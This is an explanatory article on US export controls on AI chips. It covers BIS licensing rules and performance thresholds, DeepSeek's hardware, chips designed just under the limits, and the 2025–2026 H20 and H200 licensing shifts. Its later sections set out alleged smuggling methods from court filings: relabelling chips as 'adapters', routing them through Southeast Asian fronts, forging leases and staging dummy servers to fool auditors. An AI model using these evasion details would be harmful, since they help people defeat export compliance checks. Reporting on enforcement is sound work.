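# Export controls on AI: how chips, models and know-how leak past them, and the dispute over restricting their spread abroad

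## What the controls cover, and the questions DeepSeek raised

Export controls are laws that let a government decide which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave the country, and who may receive them. The United States has long applied them to weapons technology. Since October 2022 it has also used them to keep the most powerful AI chips, the processors used to train and run large AI models, out of China. In January 2025 a Chinese company, DeepSeek, released a model that reasoned about as well as o1, a leading model from the American company OpenAI. The release started an argument, still going in December 2026, over whether the chip controls work and whether Washington controls the right things.

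### How an item comes to need a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, controls exports of goods with both civilian and military uses under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). An exporter first has to work out whether an item is "subject to the EAR", which means only that BIS has jurisdiction over it. In *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the regulations, BIS warns readers not to confuse jurisdiction with a licence requirement. An item subject to the EAR needs a licence only if another part of the regulations requires one.

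Whether an export needs a licence often depends on both the item and its destination. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a Commerce Control List, gives each entry a code, and ties the code to the countries for which an exporter needs a licence. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the rule that began the AI chip controls, created the code 3A090 for chips above certain performance thresholds and 4A090 for computers that contain them, and required a licence to send either to China. The requirement can also depend on the intended use. The same rule required a licence for certain items bound for a Chinese supercomputer, so a component might need a licence for one Chinese customer but not for another.

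The Entity List restricts exports by customer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists people, organisations and addresses that it reasonably believes are involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, or pose a significant risk of becoming involved. Each entry specifies which items need a licence and the policy BIS uses to review applications. The October 2022 rule tightened the restrictions on 28 Chinese organisations already on the list. BIS had listed four of them in 2015 over supercomputers it believed were used for nuclear explosive work.

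BIS announces in advance how it will review licence applications. An applicant should expect a refusal under a presumption of denial and a licence under a presumption of approval, while case-by-case review has no default outcome. In 2022 BIS set a presumption of denial for most applications to send the newly listed items to China. It made an exception for chipmaking equipment bound for plants in China whose owners were headquartered in the United States or certain friendly countries, and reviewed those applications case by case.

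A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2023) extended the controls to more countries. Its second chip rule used Country Group D:5, the list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China. License applications for D:5 countries and Macau faced a presumption of denial, while those for other destinations had a presumption of approval. BIS withheld the presumption of approval from any buyer whose headquarters or ultimate parent company was in Macau or a D:5 country, so that a Chinese firm could not get easier treatment by ordering through a subsidiary elsewhere. BIS also simplified the 2022 rule, although it disagreed with a commenter's complaint that only a small group of specialists could fully understand it. Washington has since revised the 2022 and 2023 policies.

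### US law travels with the goods

All US-origin items, including chips, stay subject to the EAR wherever they are. For most destinations, including China, BIS also claims jurisdiction over a foreign-made product if controlled US content makes up more than 25 per cent of its value. For some items, any amount is enough.

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, an item made abroad is also subject to the EAR if it is the "direct product" of specified technology or software, or if it comes from a plant that is itself such a product or has a major component that is. These rules matter a great deal for AI chips because Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the chips at issue, has them made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, and a chip can go from Taiwan to China without passing through the United States. The October 2022 rule added two new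 foreign-direct product rules, one for advanced computing and one for supercomputers.

US jurisdiction follows a chip abroad, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also regulate what happens to it after its first sale. BIS defines a reexport as a shipment from one foreign country to another, such as when a Malaysian company sells its servers to a buyer in Shenzhen. It defines an in-country transfer as a change of end user or end use within a single foreign country, such as when the company hands the servers to a neighbouring firm in Kuala Lumpur. Under the export definition that CustomsMobile reproduces from the regulations, goods that pass through one country on the way to another count as an export to the final destination. These rules give BIS broad legal authority, but they don't put an inspector at a sale between two foreign companies, and much of the enforcement trouble starts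 there.

### What the October 2022 rule was for

At the start of the 2022 rule, BIS wrote that China was using advanced computing to make military decisions, planning and logistics faster and more accurate, to improve autonomous systems for tasks such as radar and jamming, to design and test weapons, including nuclear and hypersonic ones, and to monitor its own citizens. BIS wanted to limit China's access to advanced chips, and its ability to develop AI and supercomputers, for these purposes. In the 2023 rule, BIS made the link to AI more direct, writing that models trained on advanced chips can themselves help to design and use such weapons. The stated aims do not include holding back Chinese companies as commercial rivals, and BIS wrote that it had tried not to interfere unduly with trade.

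The chip controls also apply to civilian buyers, and the rule contains a reason for this. Under a policy it calls military-civil fusion, China works to remove the barriers between civilian research and the defence industry. BIS argued that this makes it harder to tell which items will end up with the military, and so weakens any control that applies only when a person knows of a forbidden use. BIS was writing about Americans who help Chinese chipmakers, but the argument also applies to chips. A control based on destination avoids this problem but restricts every civilian buyer in China, which included a hedge fund with an AI laboratory.

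### DeepSeek's models and its chips

Liang Wenfeng co-founded the hedge fund, High-Flyer Capital Management, in 2015. It trades by algorithm and had been building its own data centres for years before it set up DeepSeek in 2023, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a March 2025 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

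DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, the learned numbers that make up a model, but uses only 37 billion of them to process each token, or fragment of text. This design, called a "mixture of experts", makes V3 much cheaper to train and run than its size suggests. Google had used the design for machine translation in 2020, and *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) concludes that V3's architecture was not a surprise. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 performed comparably to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading American models of the time.

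R1 followed on 20 January 2025. DeepSeek made it from V3 by reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good answers and so strengthens the reasoning that led to them. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, rates R1's reasoning as comparable to o1's. By 27 January DeepSeek's app had passed ChatGPT as the most-downloaded free app in Apple's US store, and Nvidia lost more than $600 billion of market value in a single day, though it had recovered most of that by March.

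V3 alarmed investors because it seemed to have needed so little computing. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips and reports a total of 2.788 million chip-hours: 2.664 million for the main training run, 119,000 to lengthen the text that the model can handle at once, and 5,000 for final adjustments. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the total cost is $5.576 million. The figures are consistent, since 2,048 chips need about 54 days to supply 2.664 million chip-hours and DeepSeek reported a run of just under two months.

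The $5.576 million covers only the training run for V3, with the chips priced as if rented. DeepSeek noted that it leaves out earlier research and experiments, and it also excludes the further training that produced R1. The consultancy SemiAnalysis estimated that High-Flyer and DeepSeek had spent $1.63 billion on servers. That estimate is compatible with DeepSeek's figure because it covers the cost of owning the machines rather than the cost of one training run.

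The last column below gives SemiAnalysis's breakdown of which machines they owned, the detail that matters for export controls. SemiAnalysis cited anonymous industry sources.

| Nvidia chip | Could a Chinese firm lawfully buy it? | What DeepSeek or the press reported | SemiAnalysis's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | Yes, until October 2022 | More than 10,000 at High-Flyer by mid-2022 (*Financial Times*) | 10,000 |
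| H800 | Yes, until October 2023 | 2,048 in the cluster that trained V3 (DeepSeek) | 10,000 |
| H20 | Yes, in January 2025 | | 30,000 |
| H100 | Never | Used to train R1 (some Chinese media) | At least 10,000 |

Only the last row describes a possible offence. Nvidia adapted the H100 into the H800 for the Chinese market, giving it a slower interconnect (the link over which chips exchange data) to stay within the 2022 limits. It has never been legal to sell the H100 in China or to a Chinese firm's subsidiary abroad. As CSIS pointed out, DeepSeek therefore had a motive to hide any H100s it had, so its own account is not enough to establish whether it had any.

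V3's engineering is better evidence than DeepSeek's word that it trained the model on H800s. The analyst Ben Thompson observed that many of DeepSeek's engineering tricks make most sense for someone short of interconnect speed. The V3 report supports this, since much of the engineering it describes overlaps communication with calculation so that chips spend less time waiting for data from one another. A company with plenty of H100s would have had less reason to do this. CSIS took this as a strong sign that DeepSeek used many H800s and that H800s alone could have produced V3, but the evidence does not show that DeepSeek owned no other chips.

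### What a finished model shows about its hardware

University of Virginia researchers reported in *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (April 2025) that they had "no technical evidence" that DeepSeek had got around the controls. They could not independently confirm that DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s, but calculated that its methods would yield the reported efficiency on that hardware. Their findings are consistent with DeepSeek's account but do not prove that it complied with the controls.

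The researchers said they could go no further because it is hard to infer which chips a company used from its model's performance. Investigators could buy H800s, rebuild DeepSeek's low-level code and test whether it produces the claimed speed-up of about 45 times, but that would take a lot of time and money, and a simulation would not be conclusive. The researchers suggested examining a company's power consumption, materials and staffing instead.

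That pessimism now needs some revision. In November 2026 Will DePue published Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, which is based on the models' published weights, or parameters. Training begins from random numbers, and traces of them survive in the finished model. DePue searched for the chip configuration and starting settings that would reproduce those traces. The method gave the correct hardware for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed it. The results indicate that V3 was trained on Hopper, the Nvidia generation that includes the H100 and H800, and that DeepSeek's V4 models, from April 2026, were trained on Blackwell, a newer generation that nobody may export to China without a US licence.

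DePue also estimated the size of the V3 cluster. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per active parameter per token, and V3 saw 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

At a plausible working speed per chip, that much computation would take between 2,000 and 2,500 chips two to three months, close to the 2,048 chips that DeepSeek disclosed. The match is reassuring, but it isn't independent confirmation because the estimate uses DeepSeek's own token count.

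None of this resolves the 2025 allegation, because an H800 and an H100 leave the same fingerprint. The method also cannot show where a chip was or how a company got access to it, so Unemployment Labs does not treat even the Blackwell result as proof of a violation. The method needs published weights too, which a company with something to hide could withhold.

### Gaps and evasion

A leak is any route by which a restricted party obtains what a control aims to deny it. Some leaks are gaps, which are lawful routes the rules leave open. Others are evasion, which breaks the rules through smuggling, false paperwork or other means. DeepSeek got its H800s through a gap and, if SemiAnalysis's sources were right, its H100s through evasion. Whether a shipment is legal can depend as much on the date as on the chip. A dealer could lawfully ship an H800 to China in the summer of 2023, but doing so a year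 later without a licence was a crime.

High-Flyer bought its A100s before the chips were controlled, so those purchases were not leaks. The University of Virginia's *DeepSeek's Achievements and the Implications for Policy* (2025) refers to this sort of purchase when it says that DeepSeek used "gaps and lags" in the controls to get its hardware. BIS defended the abrupt start of the 2022 rule by arguing that six months' notice would have let Chinese buyers stockpile. Yet former officials told CSIS that the government understood the H800 problem by December 2022, and the fix did not arrive until October 2023.

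Gaps and evasion call for different remedies. BIS can close a gap by rewriting a rule, and it can find one without covert intelligence, since the sales are legal and the seller has no reason to hide them. Stopping evasion takes investigators and cooperation from foreign governments and companies. The two also affect each other. Closing the gap that allowed H800 sales, for example, gave buyers a reason to smuggle. According to reporting by The Information that CSIS cites, there was effectively no demand for large-scale smuggling while H800s were on sale, because they were nearly as good as the banned chips.

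DeepSeek raised two questions. The first is whether the United States can enforce these controls at all. University of Virginia researchers noted that the system developed to keep weapons of mass destruction from weaker countries such as Iran and North Korea, and that it struggles against China, the world's second-largest economy. If DeepSeek had ten thousand H100s, it got them despite the controls and without leaving any public proof.

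The second question is what to control, which better enforcement would not answer. If DeepSeek's account is true, it trained V3 entirely on chips that Nvidia could legally sell, so even perfect enforcement of the 2022 rule would not have prevented it. DeepSeek also relied on engineering to get as much as it did out of 2,048 H800s, and it then published its methods and the model's weights for anyone to download.

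## How the rules define a restricted chip, and the chips built to fit under the line

DeepSeek could buy H800s lawfully because BIS's first definition of a restricted chip did not cover them. The October 2022 rule set two limits, one on how fast a chip calculates and one on how fast it exchanges data with other chips. A chip needed a licence for China only if it reached both, so Nvidia could keep a chip of any calculating speed outside the rule by slowing its links to other chips. BIS rewrote the definition a year later, and Nvidia designed another chip to fall outside the new one.

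### Processing performance and density

BIS scores a chip's speed as its total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second) × (bit length of the operation)

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, which is most of what a chip does when it trains or runs an AI model. The formula includes a 2 because BIS counts the multiplication and the addition separately. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number. Chips can usually do about twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones, so the score is about the same at either length, and BIS uses the highest. BIS doesn't count the speedup from sparsity, a shortcut for skipping zeros that lets Nvidia advertise speeds twice as high.

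The H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, with multiplications and additions already counted separately:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832

The 2022 limit was 4,800, just below the 4,992 of the older A100. The limit on link speed was 600 gigabytes a second, the same as the A100's.

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the link test and simplified the calculation. It added performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, counting only the area built with the three-dimensional transistors of recent manufacturing processes. Without a density test, a buyer could have assembled the same computing power from a larger number of small chips, each under the TPP limit. A data-centre chip now came under the controls if it had any of these:

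- a TPP of 4,800 or more
- a TPP of 2,400 or more and a density of 1.6 or more
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density of 3.2 or more

BIS created an exception called Notified Advanced Computing for weaker chips in this range, with a TPP below 4,800 and a density below 5.92. An exporter could ship these chips to China without a licence if it notified BIS first and BIS did not object.

| Nvidia chip | TPP | Density | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory speed (GB/s) | Caught by the 2022 limits? | Caught by the 2023 limits? |
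|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2,039 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2,039 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 | No | No |
| H200 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 4,800 | Yes | Yes |

### Designing to the limit

The A800 and H800 calculate as fast as the A100 and H100. Nvidia cut only their links, to 400 gigabytes a second.

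The H20 took more work. It has the same area of silicon as the H100, 814 square millimetres, but Nvidia switched off much of the circuitry. Density is measured over the whole area, so disabling circuits lowers both scores at once. The H20 performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second:

296 × 8 = 2,368

2,368 ÷ 814 ≈ 2.9

The H20's TPP is 1.3 per cent below the limit of 2,400, and its density is a little under 3.2, so it fell outside all three tests and didn't even need the notification.

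When a regulator publishes a threshold, chip designers reduce whatever it measures just enough to comply, and keep or improve the rest. After BIS stopped measuring the speed of links between chips, Nvidia gave the H20 the full 900 gigabytes a second. BIS had never limited memory speed, and the H20's memory is faster than the H100's.

Memory speed matters most when a model is answering questions. To produce each token, the chip has to read the parameters it is using from memory. DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token, or 37 gigabytes at one byte each. For a single stream of text, an H20 takes about 9 milliseconds to read them and an H100 about 11, while the arithmetic takes the H20 only a quarter of a millisecond. V3 is too big for one chip, but dividing it among several doesn't change the comparison. Operators serve many users at once so that they can share each read, which makes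 arithmetic matter more, but the H20 can still compete on this kind of work with the H100, which has nearly seven times its TPP.

The thresholds did put Chinese buyers at a disadvantage. Training needs a lot of arithmetic, and it takes almost seven H20s to match one H100 on total processing performance (TPP). DeepSeek's engineers had to work around the H800's slow links to other chips. But thresholds of this kind, which were meant to deny China good chips, still let it buy weaker ones.

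### What the delays let through

Nvidia had the A800 on the market within weeks of the 2022 rule, and the H800 followed in 2023. The Bureau of Industry and Security took a year to close the gap that allowed these chips. Its second rule was due to take effect on 17 November 2023, but on 23 October the government told Nvidia to apply it to data-centre chips immediately. Nvidia then sold the H20 for more than a year before the government restricted it in April 2025, including $4.6 billion worth in about the last ten weeks.

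A later ban does not recover the chips already sold, so the year's delay in banning the H800 mattered for at least as long as those chips kept working. DeepSeek was still training V3 on its H800s about a year after BIS banned their sale.

### The H20 ban and its reversal

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to send China the H20 or any other chip with similar memory or link speeds. It cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. This was the first time the controls had applied to the H20's strengths. The new limit on memory speed was 1,400 gigabytes a second, and Nvidia prepared another card for China, the RTX 6000D, with a memory speed of 1,398 gigabytes a second.

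The H20 ban lasted about four months, while smugglers kept supplying better chips. In July the administration said it would grant licences after all, and in August it began issuing them in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, got the same terms for its MI308. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* notes that some former officials objected that Washington had previously refused to bargain with Beijing over export controls. It also raises the question of what authority the government has to take a share of licensed sales, which is a real difficulty because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

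Some in Congress would rather write the limits into law. An amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would put the three 2023 tests into statute, along with bandwidth limits of 1,400 gigabytes a second for memory, 1,100 for links and 1,700 for the two combined. The H20's memory bandwidth alone would be enough to restrict it. But the authority to update the figures would begin only after 24 months, and Nvidia has designed new chips in much less time than that.

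### The January 2026 rule

President Trump went further on 8 December 2025, announcing that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which matches the H100's processing speed and has faster memory. Moolenaar (2025), the Republican chairman of the House select committee on China, objected that this could give China millions of chips "generations beyond its domestic capabilities". He asked for a briefing on the analysis behind the decision by 15 January 2026, which turned out to be the day the new rule took effect.

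The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is well below both limits. AMD's MI325X, the other chip BIS named, has a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes a second, so this time BIS seems to have set the limits to fit existing products. Nvidia's newer Blackwell B200, with a TPP of roughly 36,000, is far outside the limits.

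BIS also made it much harder to design a chip to fit under the threshold. The policy covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. For each product, the total processing performance a company ships to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it has shipped to American customers. A chip made only for China, as the H800 and H20 were, has no American sales, so its limit would be zero.

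An applicant must certify that exports won't delay any American customer's order for advanced chips, or use factory capacity that would otherwise make equally or more advanced chips for the United States. It must confirm that the chips are not for military use and that no listed organisation will use them over a network. It must also describe the final recipient's physical security and know-your-customer checks, and list the remote users it expects in China and seven other places. A recipient that rents out computing may not pass on model weights trained on the chips to users the application didn't disclose, unless BIS agrees.

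Before each shipment is exported, a sample must be tested in the United States by an independent laboratory headquartered there. Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, so they must go to the United States first, which also lets the US government collect its 25 per cent share as an import duty.

The laboratory can confirm that a chip is an H200, but to determine who will be using it six months later, BIS relies largely on what the Chinese customer tells the exporter. The agency wrote that it would routinely check relevant parts of the certifications by any method it thought appropriate, but it did not specify one.

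The new policy applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS kept the presumption of denial for shipments from third countries and for Chinese-owned companies elsewhere. On paper, Tencent therefore has a better chance of getting a licence for a data centre in Shenzhen than for one in Singapore.

### What was approved and what arrived

Licensing decisions are normally confidential. On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the export control statute to publish them. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports requests to sell China 3.4 million AI chips and approvals for more than 879,000 of them, about a quarter. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had estimated that the 50 per cent cap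 would let in about 900,000 H200-equivalents.

The approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report. They included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, all of which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. The former US official Chris McGuire called it "astonishing" that over 30 per cent of the chips sent to China had gone to such companies. The four allocations make up 31 per cent of the chips approved, but most of those chips may never have been sent. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) adds that some recipients were added to the Pentagon's list only after BIS had approved their licences. The list does not itself bar exports. The Commerce Department responded that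 the January rule had imposed significant additional security requirements.

Deliveries lagged far behind approvals. By May, Washington had cleared about ten Chinese firms to buy the H200, but none had received any. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By mid-August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). For Tencent, that was less than 7 per cent of what BIS had approved.

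Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, then told investors on 17 November that the company was no longer shipping the chips to China. *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (The Express Tribune, 2026) notes that she gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the latest quarter, and *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that the company left Chinese data-centre revenue out of its next forecast. The loss is small compared with the $107.6 billion in total data-centre revenue that Nvidia reported for that quarter.

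If the $2.4 billion was all for H200s, at an assumed price of $25,000 to $30,000 each, it would correspond to roughly 80,000 to 96,000 chips, around a tenth of the number approved.

### Beijing's own limits

Chinese technology firms had ordered more than 2 million H200s for 2026, while Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock, according to Reuters figures that Quartz cited in January. But the Chinese government held back deliveries for most of the year.

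Beijing discouraged purchases of the H20 after Washington allowed its sale again, then in September 2025 told large technology firms to stop ordering the RTX 6000D. In January 2026 Chinese customs told shipping agents that the H200 could not enter the country. *China approves import of high-end Nvidia AI chips after weeks of uncertainty* reports that later that month the government approved purchases of more than 400,000 H200s by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. But by May the government had told firms to pause their orders and was reviewing the security of its chip supply, according to The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms*.

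Beijing has wavered because of a disagreement over what China needs most. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* found both sides in authoritative Chinese commentary. Some writers argue that a shortage of advanced computing is the main thing holding back Chinese AI and that China should buy the best chips it can get. Others warn that buying them leaves China dependent on a supplier that Washington can cut off, and the H20's history gives them reason to worry. Beijing also wants customers for its own chipmakers. Liu reported in *China Plans to Let Top AI Firms Buy Limited Amount of Nvidia* that officials planned to let some of the biggest AI companies buy a small number of H200s because soaring demand had caused a shortage.

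By August the Chinese government was issuing import licences case by case, so a sale needed permission from both Washington and Beijing. Most of each company's American-approved allowance had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. In practice that meant Hong Kong, which US export rules treat as part of China. But Hong Kong cannot supply the power to run the chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. The requirement to keep chips outside the mainland may explain how Nvidia's sales could exceed the roughly 10,000 chips that each of several firms is known to have received.

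Chinese buyers can still get less powerful Nvidia cards that comply with the rules, but Downing (2026) found in November that these were also running short (*Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*).

### The empty office in Beijing

In November 2026, Swanson, Huang and Bradsher (2026) reported in *The New York Times* that Washington had approved H200 sales to New Matrix, a company whose Beijing office was vacant. The article also appeared in The Business Times as *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026). New Matrix had permission to assemble H200s into servers, so it would handle chips on their way to other users.

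*The New York Times* found that New Matrix's listed address, in an industrial park on the north-western edge of Beijing, was an unfinished shell with wires hanging from the ceiling. The company was not in the building's directory, and the property managers had no record of it. It was 17 months old. Chinese corporate records linked its owners to a private equity fund that the United States put on a trade blacklist in 2024, and two analysts who examined the records thought New Matrix might be a front for firms associated with that fund. Peng (2026), writing for the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, stressed that this was the analysts' conjecture and not a government finding. The *Times* had raised similar doubts in September about Maginfra, another approved firm.

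The empty registered office casts doubt on the review, since the newspaper learned a good deal just by visiting the address. It does not prove that anyone diverted chips, and the article did not trace any to a forbidden user. The House Foreign Affairs Committee later said that the licence records included requests by Nvidia to rely on "possible chip-smuggling fronts" for its sales. The January rule may be partly at fault, because its main security requirements apply to the "ultimate consignee", the final recipient of the chips. A company that only builds servers and passes them on may not count as one.

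## How restricted chips are diverted through third countries

Diversion means sending a controlled item to a different user or country from the one declared. Smugglers do it mainly by lying about who the end customer is, and court papers show in some detail which checks failed to catch the lies. Restricted chips usually pass through several intermediaries between Nvidia and whoever finally runs a model on them. Each intermediary knows its own customer but has to take someone's word for what that customer will do with the chips. New Matrix, the company with the vacant Beijing office, had permission to build H200s into servers for other companies to use.

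### What each seller can see

Nvidia supplies most of its data-centre chips to server builders such as Super Micro and Dell. A builder typically buys a baseboard with eight Nvidia chips already mounted, adds ordinary processors, memory and cooling, and sells the finished server directly or through a distributor. The distributor may sell to a reseller, and the reseller to the company that will use the machine. If that company has no data centre, it rents space in someone else's.

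Nvidia knows how many chips a server builder has ordered, but it does not deliver the servers. The builder has a purchase order, the name of a declared end user and any supporting documents the buyer sends, and it can ask to inspect the site. A reseller knows who is paying, but the payer may be a front for someone else.

Employees of companies in the supply chain can also take part in the diversion. In August 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors indicted nine people and alleged that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip, had entered China, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Focus Taiwan reported that the accused include a distribution manager at Nvidia's Taiwan office, sales managers at Super Micro's Taiwan branch and the chief executive of a distributor. Prosecutors also indicted a project manager at a data-centre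 company and the head of a customs-clearance firm. If the charges are true, the smugglers had help from someone at almost every company in that chain.

Smugglers route chips through third countries because, for years, exporters needed a licence from BIS to send an H100 to China but not to an ordinary buyer in Singapore, Malaysia or Thailand. BIS therefore never examined the first leg of the journey, and a smuggler only had to convince a private company that wanted the sale. The second leg, from Southeast Asia to China, is a reexport and does need a licence, but the foreign companies involved do not intend to apply for one. Since November 2026, BIS has required licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States.

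Nvidia argues that diversion is "a recipe for failure" because the company provides no service or support for diverted systems (Gerut, 2026, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*). The lack of support must make a smuggled server worth less to its buyer. But Greg Thomas, whose firm monitors grey-market chip sales, told Gerut that "the money is just too good", and the sums in the cases below suggest that many buyers accept the risk.

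### A route through American warehouses

*Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025) describes one route from purchase to export. Fox, a BIS special agent, swore the affidavit against Benlin Yuan, president of a Virginia IT company whose parent company is in Beijing. Such an affidavit has to show only probable cause, so it does not establish guilt.

Fox alleges that between October 2024 and May 2025 a Houston company bought at least $60 million worth of H100s and H200s from a large American technology firm. Some of the money came from China, and at least $1.5 million came directly from a Hong Kong logistics company that was the real customer for some of the chips. The buyers claimed that the chips were for users in the United States, or in places such as Taiwan and Thailand where exports needed no licence. At American warehouses, workers replaced the Nvidia labels with labels bearing the name SANDKYAN,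 which investigators believe is a fake company. The export paperwork described the goods as "adapters" or "contactor controllers". Shipping records show that chips the Houston company had bought ended up in mainland China and Hong Kong, some via Singapore and Malaysia.

No export check applied to the original purchase, because a sale from one American company to another is not an export. The warehouse company was unlikely to notice anything either, since its orders usually gave only the number of pallets and their weight and dimensions. Customs officers rely on the exporter's own description of the goods, given in an electronic declaration that must be filed for goods worth $2,500 or more. The relabelling made the goods match the false description if anyone opened a box.

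On 10 May 2025 agents received a tip about pallets of Nvidia chips in a New Jersey warehouse, and two days later they watched people relabelling them. BIS then detained the chips. The intended recipient thought an undercover agent had stolen them, and an associate offered $1 million for their release, provided inspectors could look at them first. Yuan allegedly helped organise the six inspectors, at least four of whom worked for the Virginia company, and agreed to make sure they did not mention China. According to Fox, Yuan also helped plan a false story about the customer to tell BIS, and told an employee not to put fake labels on another batch because the labels might look suspicious.

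O'Neill (2025), another Commerce Department agent, swore a separate complaint that accuses Fanyue Gong of conspiracy and smuggling over the same period.

### The Super Micro case

Outsiders allegedly deceived the seller in the Houston case, but in a much larger New York case prosecutors accuse the seller's own managers. On 19 March 2026 they unsealed an indictment of three people connected with Super Micro, a Californian server builder. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the company, ran its business development and sat on its board. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

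The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the alleged method. Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China, and directed executives at a Southeast Asian firm, "Company-1", to order servers in the firm's name. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them through its facilities in Taiwan to Company-1. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The defendants and Company-1's executives forged records to persuade Super Micro's own staff that Company-1 would use the servers. The servers contained controlled H100, H200 and B200 chips, and nobody had a licence to export them to China.

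Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that "massive quantities" of these servers went to China, but the only amount they specify is at least $510 million worth, diverted between late April and mid-May 2025.

As Company-1's orders grew, Super Micro's compliance team put shipments on hold and began audits, according to the summary of the indictment in *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang also allegedly helped manage the auditors' access, arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases indicating that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying. The leases suggest that the compliance team was rightly asking where a company of that size could put so many servers, but its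 own colleagues had allegedly helped forge the documents it was checking.

Prosecutors say the defendants also staged thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working replicas, where Company-1 was supposed to be storing the real ones. The compliance team recorded 2,107 servers during an audit in August 2025. The indictment alleges that one auditor was off-site at the time, enjoying entertainment that Company-1 had paid for, while Sun supplied photographs and videos of the replicas, according to a CNN report carried by KION.

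The count should have raised questions even if every server had been real. Even at $500,000 each, a high price for an eight-chip server, $2.5 billion would buy 5,000 servers, more than twice the number counted. The difference could be innocent, since Company-1 may have received some servers later or kept them elsewhere.

The Commerce Department arranged its own inspection in December 2025. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker preparing the same replicas for it, using a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers and attach them to the replicas and their boxes. At the inspection, Sun allegedly posed as an assistant at the buyer's law firm and made false statements to a Commerce officer. A replica with a genuine serial number can pass if inspectors only compare boxes with a list and don't ask to see the machine running.

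Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The four counts include conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. The plea agreement, which EconoTimes dates to 12 November, requires Sun to provide information and testimony if prosecutors ask. A judge is due to sentence Sun on 8 September 2027.

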